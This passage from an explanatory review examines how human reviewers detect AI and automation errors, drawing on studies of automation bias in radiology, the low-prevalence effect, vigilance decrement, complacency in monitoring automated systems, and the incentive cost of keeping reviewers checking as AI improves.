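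In another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists became more accurate with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is an efficient way to search if the AI has marked the right place, but it makes a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

### Do the best readers lose the most?

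*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the earlier British trial, in which the 50 readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers. On average, CAD made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. Povyakalo's group suspected that this average hid gains for some readers and losses for others.

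They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured a reader's skill, also without CAD, as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who is always right. They used a regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance of a recall at each level of skill and difficulty.

For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The loss was larger in percentage points but affected far fewer readings. It amounts to about 13 fewer correct decisions over 90 readings, compared with about 32 more over 1,980 readings for the gain.

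This pattern has a plausible explanation. The software marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones, so it gave little help where readers most needed it. On their own, the best six readers found 40% of the harder cancers, compared with only 29% for the less skilled readers, so the best six had more correct detections to lose.

However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers set the boundaries between the groups after seeing where the effects were. When they separated the cancers that CAD had marked correctly from those it had not, they found no significant effect on the best readers for either set of cancers. So the analysis does not show that CAD's failure to mark cancers caused the loss.

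Luck is another possible cause. The six "best" readers were identified from their results in the session without CAD, and some of them probably had a good day that they could not repeat. Readers in this trial changed their decision about the same case between the two sessions about 28% of the time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck influenced the results much, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But with only six readers and 15 cancers, luck still seems a serious possibility.

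### Wrong alarms and wrong ratings

Experience seems to protect better against false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on brain scans. An aneurysm is a bulge in the wall of an artery that can burst and cause dangerous bleeding. The radiologists judged 20 scans twice, once with a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Half of each session's scans came with AI and half without, so session order is less of a problem than in Taib's study.

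The three least experienced radiologists had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. Without AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely marked vessel had no aneurysm, but with AI they were certain in only seven. They also recommended follow-up magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) 21 times with AI, compared with nine times without it. The three with moderate experience were certain in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The three most experienced were certain in 19 either way.

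The AI also helped the least experienced group, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital that took the AI away from them to avoid false alarms would probably miss more aneurysms. The experiment did not test how radiologists respond when the AI misses an aneurysm, but many of them assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program for high sensitivity and showed little concern about what it might have missed.

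Wrong advice can mislead experienced readers too, at least when the AI offers a full judgment of the case. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the findings are. Each mammogram came with a rating that appeared to be an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

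When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced group chose correctly 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and the very experienced 45.5%. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

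The experiment compares how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions. It doesn't show how they would have done alone, because everyone saw a suggestion for every mammogram. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about the patient, since neighbouring categories can call for the same next step.

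Another worry is that the cases with wrong advice might have been harder. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* by preparing two versions of each of 15 cases, one with a sensible AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate. Each of 20 radiology trainees saw only one version of each case. Trainees in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was sensible and 45% when it was wrong. For the cancer cases alone, the rate fell from 92% to 48%.

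Trainees in their last two years hardly changed, at 91% and 89%. They gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 from the junior trainees, so they seem to have recognised the errors. But the errors were glaring, at least 33 percentage points away from the sensible estimates. The cases were also written descriptions rather than images, so the trainees didn't have to spot the lesion. Senior trainees might do worse with subtler errors, or if they had to find the cancer first.

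*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. So part of what researchers call automation bias may just be the way people take advice when they are unsure.

### How much harm would this do in a clinic?

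In all these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than it should be in a clinic. The software missed two thirds of the cancers in Alberdi's set, and the AI was wrong in 28 of Taib's 60 cases and 12 of Dratsch's 40. Dratsch's experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, as Sánchez points out, but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

We can't easily tell whether the effect in clinics is larger or smaller than in these studies. Each error could do more harm in a clinic, where errors are rarer, because readers who see many errors may become suspicious of the computer. But the effect could also be smaller, since Alberdi's and Dratsch's readers first saw the computer do well and then met a sudden run of errors, with little chance to adjust. They may also have taken less care than they would at work, because no patient depended on their answers.

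Bin Zheng's group tested how the quality of the software affected readers. Seven radiologists read the same kind of mammograms with no marks and with four sets of marks, which differed in how many cancers they missed and how many harmless spots they flagged. When the marks got worse on both counts, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unmarked areas, according to the handbook chapter. This is the opposite of the common worry that human review gets worse as AI gets better. But the study was small and used old software, and even the best marks were far too unreliable for readers to stop expecting errors.

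The experiments measure harm per machine error, so the total harm is that figure multiplied by the number of errors. Suppose that 90 of 10,000 women have cancer, and that a program's failure to mark a cancer lowers the chance that a reader finds it from 54% to 33%, as in Alberdi's experiment. The table shows how many more cancers readers would miss with each of three programs, and how much their sensitivity to marked cancers would have to rise to make up for it.

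| Share of cancers left unmarked | Unmarked cancers | Extra cancers missed | Gain needed on marked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 60 | 12.6 | 42 points |
| 20% | 18 | 3.8 | 5.3 points |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 points |

Readers could hardly have benefited overall from the software in Alberdi's set. If a program left 5% of cancers unmarked, though, a small gain on the other 95% would be enough for an overall benefit.

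Readers might trust the program more as it improves, so the harm per error may rise above 21 points. Assuming the better program's misses are no easier for readers to find than the worse program's, the harm can't exceed 54 points, because readers working alone would find only 54% of those cancers. Even if readers went from catching 33% of the unmarked cancers to catching none, the best program would cause them to miss about 2.4 cancers they would have found alone, compared with 3.8 for the program that leaves 20% unmarked.

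In Dratsch's study, inexperienced radiologists chose the wrong category for about 20% of mammograms even when the AI's suggestion was right. If their error rates with right and wrong advice stayed the same as the AI improved, most of their errors would eventually occur when the advice was right. With an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, they would misclassify about 24 in every 100 mammograms after wrong advice and 14 after right advice. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, those numbers would be less than 1 and about 20. The radiologists would then be right about 79% of the time, compared with 99% for the AI alone.

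Wrong alarms can lead to many errors. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people scanned have an aneurysm, and that the AI detects 91.2% of these and clears 83.5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the AI would miss about 18 aneurysms and raise about 1,600 wrong alarms. In the experiment, the least experienced radiologists recommended an extra MRI scan for four in ten of the wrong alarms. At that rate, they would recommend about 650 unnecessary scans.

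They would probably not keep that up for long, because only about one alarm in ten would be right, and anyone who followed up the alarms would soon notice. The experienced radiologists added no scans in the experiment, but they might do so at work. Two of the nine participants said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm.

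## Why are rare errors harder to catch?

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when no software misleads them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005. Their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

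Wolfe describes a later experiment in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, in which untrained observers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of bags. The same kinds of threat appeared at two rates, the equivalent of 20 threats in 40 bags or 20 in 1,000. The observers missed about 20% of the threats at the higher rate and about 40% at the lower one.

Some of these misses may come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who have answered "no" dozens of times may do so again before they have finished looking. They can catch some of these mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. But radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare, and they are less likely to file a patient's report by reflex.

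### Why a careful reviewer lets more errors through

Signal detection theory offers an explanation that doesn't depend on reviewers being careless. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes the basic idea that the two kinds of thing a person has to tell apart often look alike, so any rule for separating them will produce some mistakes.

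Suppose a number *x* represents how wrong each AI output looks to the reviewer. For correct outputs, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For errors, the curve has the same shape but an average of *d*′, which measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. The reviewer objects whenever *x* is above some threshold.

An error is e^(*d*′*x* − *d*′²/2) times as likely as a correct output to give the impression *x*. If a share *p* of all outputs are wrong, the odds that this one is wrong are that number multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object when the odds are better than even, which happens when

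*x* > *d*′/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*′.

*Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys' decisions, uses an equivalent formula. The second term is zero when half of the outputs are wrong and grows as errors become rarer. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs and a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs objected to |
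|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 539 | 161 |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 166 | 16 |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in all three rows. But when 49 outputs are correct for every wrong one, an output that looks moderately suspicious is usually correct.

If the reviewer kept the threshold at 1 when only 2% of outputs were wrong, they would catch 168 of the 200 errors instead of 34, but they would also object to 1,555 correct outputs. If each of those mistaken objections replaced a correct output with a wrong one, the review would leave nearly eight times as many errors as no review. In this model, the reviewer avoids making a good AI's output worse by raising the threshold, which also lowers the catch rate.

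This assumes that a missed error and a wrongful objection are equally bad. If a miss is *K* times as bad, the odds in the formula become (1 − *p*)/(*Kp*). At an error rate of 2%, a *K* of 49 exactly cancels the rarity of errors, so the best threshold returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%. However, the reviewer then makes between 11 and 12 more wrongful objections for each extra error caught.

People seem to adjust less than the formula implies they should. Wolfe's baggage screeners caught about 80% of threats when half of the bags contained one, which implies a *d*′ of about 1.7 if they treated both kinds of mistake equally. When only 2% of bags contained a threat, they would have made the fewest mistakes by catching only about 7% of threats, but they caught 60%. They may have considered a missed threat much worse than a false alarm, or they may not have adjusted fully.

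An experiment with a medical labelling app suggests that people often notice something about the cases they miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users judge images of white blood cells, a fifth of which were blasts (cancerous cells). Some users estimated the probability that each cell was a blast. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates using images with known answers, then averaged nine estimates per image. A 50% cut-off on these averages missed more than half of the blasts. Yet in one set of averages, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

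When Epping's group rescaled the averages, again using images with known answers, the miss rate fell to about 9%, and only about 3% of healthy cells were wrongly flagged. Part of this improvement reversed the effect of the first adjustment, which had raised individual miss rates from 35–40% to about 60%. But the final miss rate was also lower than that of crowds whose answers had not been adjusted. Nobody looked at the cells again, so the improvement came entirely from adjusting the answers people had already given.

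### Does it happen to radiologists at work?

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal screening work of a Boston hospital. Each went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. This raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers.

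The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could be due to chance. The 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were all visible, since each was found by at least one of the six readers in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when a real patient's health seems to be at stake. That is reasonable, but people may also concentrate harder when they know someone is scoring them.

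The figures don't fit a simple change of threshold very well, either. Given the skill the readers showed in the laboratory, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% should have lowered detection by about five percentage points, not 18. Chance could account for some of the gap, since the set included only 50 healthy women. The readers may also have stopped searching too early to look at some of the cancers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory of the prevalence effect, in which people demand more evidence before calling something a target and also give up the search sooner.

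A Swedish study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), found a similar pattern with more cases but a weaker comparison. It used 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them without knowing the proportion of cancers, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. All three sets of results include the consensus discussion that followed the individual readings.

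| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall women. This probably explains only part of the difference. If the original readers had just lowered their threshold for recall until they found 81% of the cancers, their specificity should have dropped to about 94%, not 67%. The study readers were different people, and they had no earlier mammograms or patient histories to consult, which must have made healthy women harder to recognise.

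The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its advice moved the readers back towards their usual threshold for suspecting cancer. They raised 71 fewer false alarms but found 23 fewer cancers. Using AI to sort mammograms by risk could shift readers' thresholds in a similar way, because cancer would be more common than usual in the high-risk pile and rarer in the low-risk pile. Al-Bazzaz's group expects readers to miss a larger share of the cancers in the low-risk pile.

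Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that neither experts nor novices missed a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was easy. The formula also predicts a smaller effect on easy tasks. With a *d*′ of 4, the best catch rate falls only from 98% to 85% as errors go from half of the cases to 2%.

### Fading attention is a different problem

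Reviewers might also miss rare errors because their attention fades over a long session, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. The idea dates from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on duty (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). In later experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours, looking for occasional double jumps, and their performance also dropped after half an hour.

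*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a double jump of the clock hand is over in a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. So results from radar and clock-watching may not apply to screening.

The British CO-OPS trial tested this in ordinary screening (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*). Two readers in England judge each mammogram, usually working through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. In the trial, the two readers went through a randomly chosen half of the batches in opposite orders.

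The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers reviewed cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, and the recall rates were also nearly identical. In most centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit of using opposite orders, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that prevented this.

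Readers apparently tired little, so the new reading order had little fatigue to correct. Individual readers were about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th mammogram of a batch as in the first, although the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over the batch.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so fatigue might not have had time to set in. In the 2024 study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treated consecutive batches as one session if the reader had not taken a break of 20 minutes or more between them. Over the course of 200 mammograms, which took most readers more than two hours, the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2% and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of cancers found did not change significantly.

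That result doesn't rule out a small loss. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five further mammograms, which compounds to about 8% over 200 mammograms, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 3% higher. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, as readers went through their first 100 mammograms, the number of cancers they found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women and the number of false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000.

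Taylor-Phillips's group thinks a rising threshold for recall explains both countries' results better than fading attention does. If readers start by recalling women on very slight evidence, they can require more evidence for a while without missing many more cancers.

These readers chose their own pace and breaks, so the findings provide little evidence about exhausted staff. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies appeared in 2% of their reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% of earlier reports.

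### Which remedies fit which cause?

If attention fades, reviewers need breaks and shorter sessions. Some safety rules are already based on this assumption, and require cervical screeners to take a break every 10 to 15 minutes and airport baggage screeners every 20 to 30. But a well-rested reviewer who objects only on strong evidence will still let doubtful cases through. To catch more of them, the reviewer has to object on weaker evidence, which also raises more false alarms.

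Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. These bursts also led to more false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

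Epping's group did something similar on the labelling app. Users got immediate feedback on some images, and the researchers raised the share of blasts among those images from 20% to 50%. Users then missed fewer blasts among the other images, where the share stayed at 20%, but again raised more false alarms. Placing known errors among real cases might work partly this way, although inserted test cases did no better than double reading in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

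Telling reviewers that a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm probably won't restore the 84% catch rate. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence influenced their searches more than reward did.

Making errors easier to recognise avoids the trade-off between misses and false alarms. At an error rate of 2%, raising *d*′ from 2 to 4 would lift the best catch rate from 17% to 85% without increasing false alarms. Reviewers of AI-written text might get some of that benefit from seeing the source next to each claim.

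### From rare cancers to rare AI errors

*Flow-by-Flow* applies the prevalence effect to AI, and argues that reviewers will miss a disproportionate share of errors as these become rare. The reasoning behind the threshold supports this, since it applies to any uncertain judgment. The effect also doesn't depend on searching a complicated picture. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students judged one blood cell at a time and missed 51% of blasts when these made up 10% of the images. Taking a majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because most of them shared the same bias.

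But these experiments varied how common the targets were, not how often an AI was wrong, and feedback may be important. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became stricter about rare targets only if they learned whether each answer was right. Without feedback, their threshold hardly changed, and in some classification tasks it fell, so they began to put borderline cases in the rare category. An editor who never finds out which AI errors got through might therefore "correct" more and more sentences that were fine.

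Many reviewers probably hear about the errors they catch but seldom about those they miss. They would then think errors are rarer than they are, and set their threshold too high even by the formula's standard.

Some kinds of AI error are also much rarer than AI errors overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer who is good at spotting an AI's usual mistakes could easily miss an unusual one.

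A better AI may also make subtler mistakes, whereas cancers look the same however good the software is. If *d*′ fell from 2 to 1.5 at an error rate of 2%, the best catch rate would drop from 17% to about 3%. These figures all assume that the reviewer examines every output with the same care. A reviewer who looks less closely because the AI is usually right would catch even fewer errors.

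## Do people check less, and lose skill, when the machine is usually right?

To find out whether people check a machine less when it is usually right, researchers have to vary how often it fails and measure how people respond. Psychologists have run such experiments with simulated aircraft instruments since the early 1990s.

### Watching automated gauges

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of its normal range. The software usually detected and fixed the fault. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

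For some participants, the software caught a constant share of the faults, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or nine of 16 (56%). For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants whose software switched were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software stayed constant continued to miss many more.

Among the people with steady software, though, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Those who had to catch two faults every ten minutes did about as well as those who had to catch seven. This comparison matters most for predicting the effect of better AI, but if the groups were of equal size, it compared six people with six and could easily have missed a large effect. Even the more reliable program failed about once every five minutes, far more often than anyone would accept in an aircraft.

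*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gives a fuller account of the research, covering two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, a gap appeared between how well people caught failures when the software's reliability was steady and when it changed. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability. So people could notice the faults, but stopped noticing them when they had other work to do.

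People with the changeable software caught more faults without doing any worse with the joystick or the fuel, so the others could apparently have watched the gauges better with little harm to those tasks. This looks like complacency, which means checking a machine less than the situation calls for. But the experimenters had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so ignoring the gauges might have been a sensible choice. Parasuraman's group suggests that people who meet a machine that always behaves the same way judge it early and stop looking for evidence that they are wrong.

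Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable, an effect the earlier experiment had not found. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They trusted the system more as its reliability rose, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. Their monitoring also got worse with experience, and was worse when the displays were more complicated to check. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, which seems to describe the same two studies, adds that people who reported more trust in the automation were poorer monitors overall.

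These results are good evidence that the catch rate falls as a machine improves, but weaker evidence that people check less, because the prevalence effect could cause the same drop. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to record where people look or how long they spend checking.

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, did record where people looked. Their 96 participants each monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants divided their attention about equally among the displays and detected a similar share of failures on each. That seems to contradict Bailey and Scerbo, but both results could be right if people form one opinion of a whole system and check all its parts accordingly. Someone reviewing an AI that is excellent at grammar and poor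 at arithmetic might then check both equally, wasting effort on the grammar and missing errors in the arithmetic.

Foroughi's participants also missed failures about two and a half times as often when the automation failed to raise an alarm as when it raised a false one. Similarly, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, found that people let a machine's warnings direct their attention. In simulated air traffic control, 192 people used automation that failed once. Some had a program that automatically resolved conflicts between aircraft. Adding a second program that highlighted the conflicts cut the share of people who missed the failure by eight percentage points when the highlighting worked. When the highlighting failed too, that share was 15 points higher than with the first program alone.

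### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

The best-known recent test is a field experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on the applicants' maths ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters received their usual hourly pay, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

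Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without help and eight with the AI, learning each time whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, for which they got no feedback.

Recruiters who worked alone spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 75% AI about 30 seconds, and those with the 85% AI about 19. People put in less effort with the better AI than with the worse one, but they took about as long with the better AI as with no AI, so the difference may be mainly that the worse AI made people work harder. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application hardly differed between the groups.

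Dell’Acqua doesn't report a catch rate, but his figures allow a rough estimate. The decision was yes or no, so a recruiter who departed from the AI's advice either fixed an error or created one. The share of advice that recruiters followed gives the total number of departures, and their accuracy shows how many of these were improvements. For 1,000 applications, the results are approximately:

| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Advice followed | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Remaining errors |
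|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 53% | 237 | 233 | 246 |
| 85% | 150 | 74% | 78 | 184 | 256 |
| 100% | 0 | 85% | 0 | 152 | 152 |

The estimated catch rate fell from about 95% with the worse AI to about 52% with the better one. The 95% figure is surprisingly high for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, and it is sensitive to small errors in the estimates. The two AIs also made different mistakes, and the worse AI's may have been easier to spot. Even so, the gap is so wide that the true catch rate probably fell.

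Dell'Acqua's headline claim, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions, rests on weaker evidence. They were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% for recruiters with the worse AI, and chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also took account of the recruiters' confidence, those with the better AI did worse, but the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The experiment shows more clearly that making the AI ten percentage points more accurate did not noticeably improve the final decisions.

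In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from the same numbers, arguing that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. He points out that recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept everything it recommended. The table supports him, since fewer than a third of these recruiters' departures from the AI's advice were improvements. Recruiters with the perfect AI had even less reason to intervene, and still made about 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions.

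Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions for the two AIs differed in several small ways, such as "very well" instead of "well" for past performance, so it is hard to know what recruiters were reacting to. He is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would replicate.

His advice to follow the AI is right for this task, but it depends on knowing that the AI is better than the person. Dell'Acqua could know this because he had the applicants' test scores. An employer usually learns how good a new hire is much later, if ever, and a recruiter in an ordinary job may have information about a candidate that the software lacks. Always following the AI would also leave all 150 of its errors uncorrected, which may be unacceptable if some are very harmful.

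### When the AI overtakes the reviewer

The experiment fits the pattern in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two only when the human was better alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were slightly less accurate alone than the 75% accurate AI, and matched it when they had its help. They were much less accurate alone than the 85% accurate AI, and with its help they still scored about 11 points below it. The experiment is useful support for the pattern because Dell'Acqua varied the AI while keeping the task and the kind of reviewer the same, which the meta-analysis mostly could not do.

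The pattern has limits. MIT Sloan's summary of the meta-analysis lists creating content among the tasks where combining people and AI looks most promising. Some later research also finds gains over AI alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes that partly cancelled out.

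Pooling differs from review, so it doesn't contradict Vaccaro's result. When a computer combines separate answers, nobody can overrule a better partner. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may adopt its mistakes, and also has the final say. People who do worse than an AI overall can still have knowledge the AI lacks, but a procedure has to use that knowledge without also adding their mistakes.

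### What it costs to keep people checking

Employers could try to prevent neglect by paying reviewers for results. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI improves, because they have to spend effort checking outputs that are almost always correct. Bastani and Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox.

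As a simplified example, suppose checking one output takes effort the reviewer values at $5 and catches 80% of errors. If the AI's error rate is *q*, a reviewer who earns a reward *R* for each error caught can expect to earn 0.8*qR* from a check. Checking is worthwhile only if this exceeds $5, so *R* must exceed $6.25/*q*. The employer might pay the reward for each error caught or, if it can only see whether the final output is right, for each correct output. The minimum reward is the same either way, because a check raises the chance of earning it by 0.8*q* in both cases, but the employer's total cost differs.

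| AI error rate | Minimum reward | Average pay per output, if paid for caught errors | Average pay per output, if paid for correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $62.50 | $5 | $61.25 |
| 1% | $625 | $5 | $623.75 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | $5 | $6,248.75 |

If the employer pays for caught errors, the average cost of a check stays at $5, but the cost of each caught error rises as errors become rarer. When the error rate is 0.1%, the reviewer has to check 1,250 outputs to catch one error, which costs $6,250. An employer may reasonably decide that this is worth paying to catch a missed cancer but not a typing mistake.

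Paying for correct outputs costs the employer far more, because the reward has to be just as large but is paid nearly every time, mostly for work that the AI got right on its own. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this problem is general. If pay is proportional to accuracy, the average payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/*q*. Other pay formulas may slow the growth, but the payment still has to rise without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

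The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't see how hard they work or charge them for mistakes. Few jobs fit these assumptions exactly. A doctor may check carefully out of concern for patients or fear of a lawsuit, and a manager can see how long someone spent on a document. Yin and colleagues also show that employers can avoid the problem by planting errors and rewarding reviewers who catch them, since employers decide how common those errors are.

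According to Knowledge at Wharton, an employer facing these costs might rationally limit its use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Another suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check. That could save a lot of effort, but Foroughi's participants did not pay more attention to their least reliable display, so employers may have to tell people where the AI is weak.

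### Sensible neglect and mistaken neglect

Checking a better AI less can be a good decision, as in Lijo's model. Qi and Wang reach a similar conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). In their model, a person divides limited time between doing each project well and taking on more projects. If the person judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases the total amount of successful work, because the time saved on each project goes into others.

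The result changes if people overrate the AI. They then cut their effort too much, and over some range a better AI can reduce the total. If they underrate it, a better AI still helps, but less than it could. In this model, the harm comes from the mistaken belief, so telling people how good the AI is would prevent it.

Reviewers with correct beliefs about the AI may still check less than their employer would like if the two want different things. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who understand the AI perfectly but bear only part of the loss from a failure. In its main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, while the institution gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker gives it.

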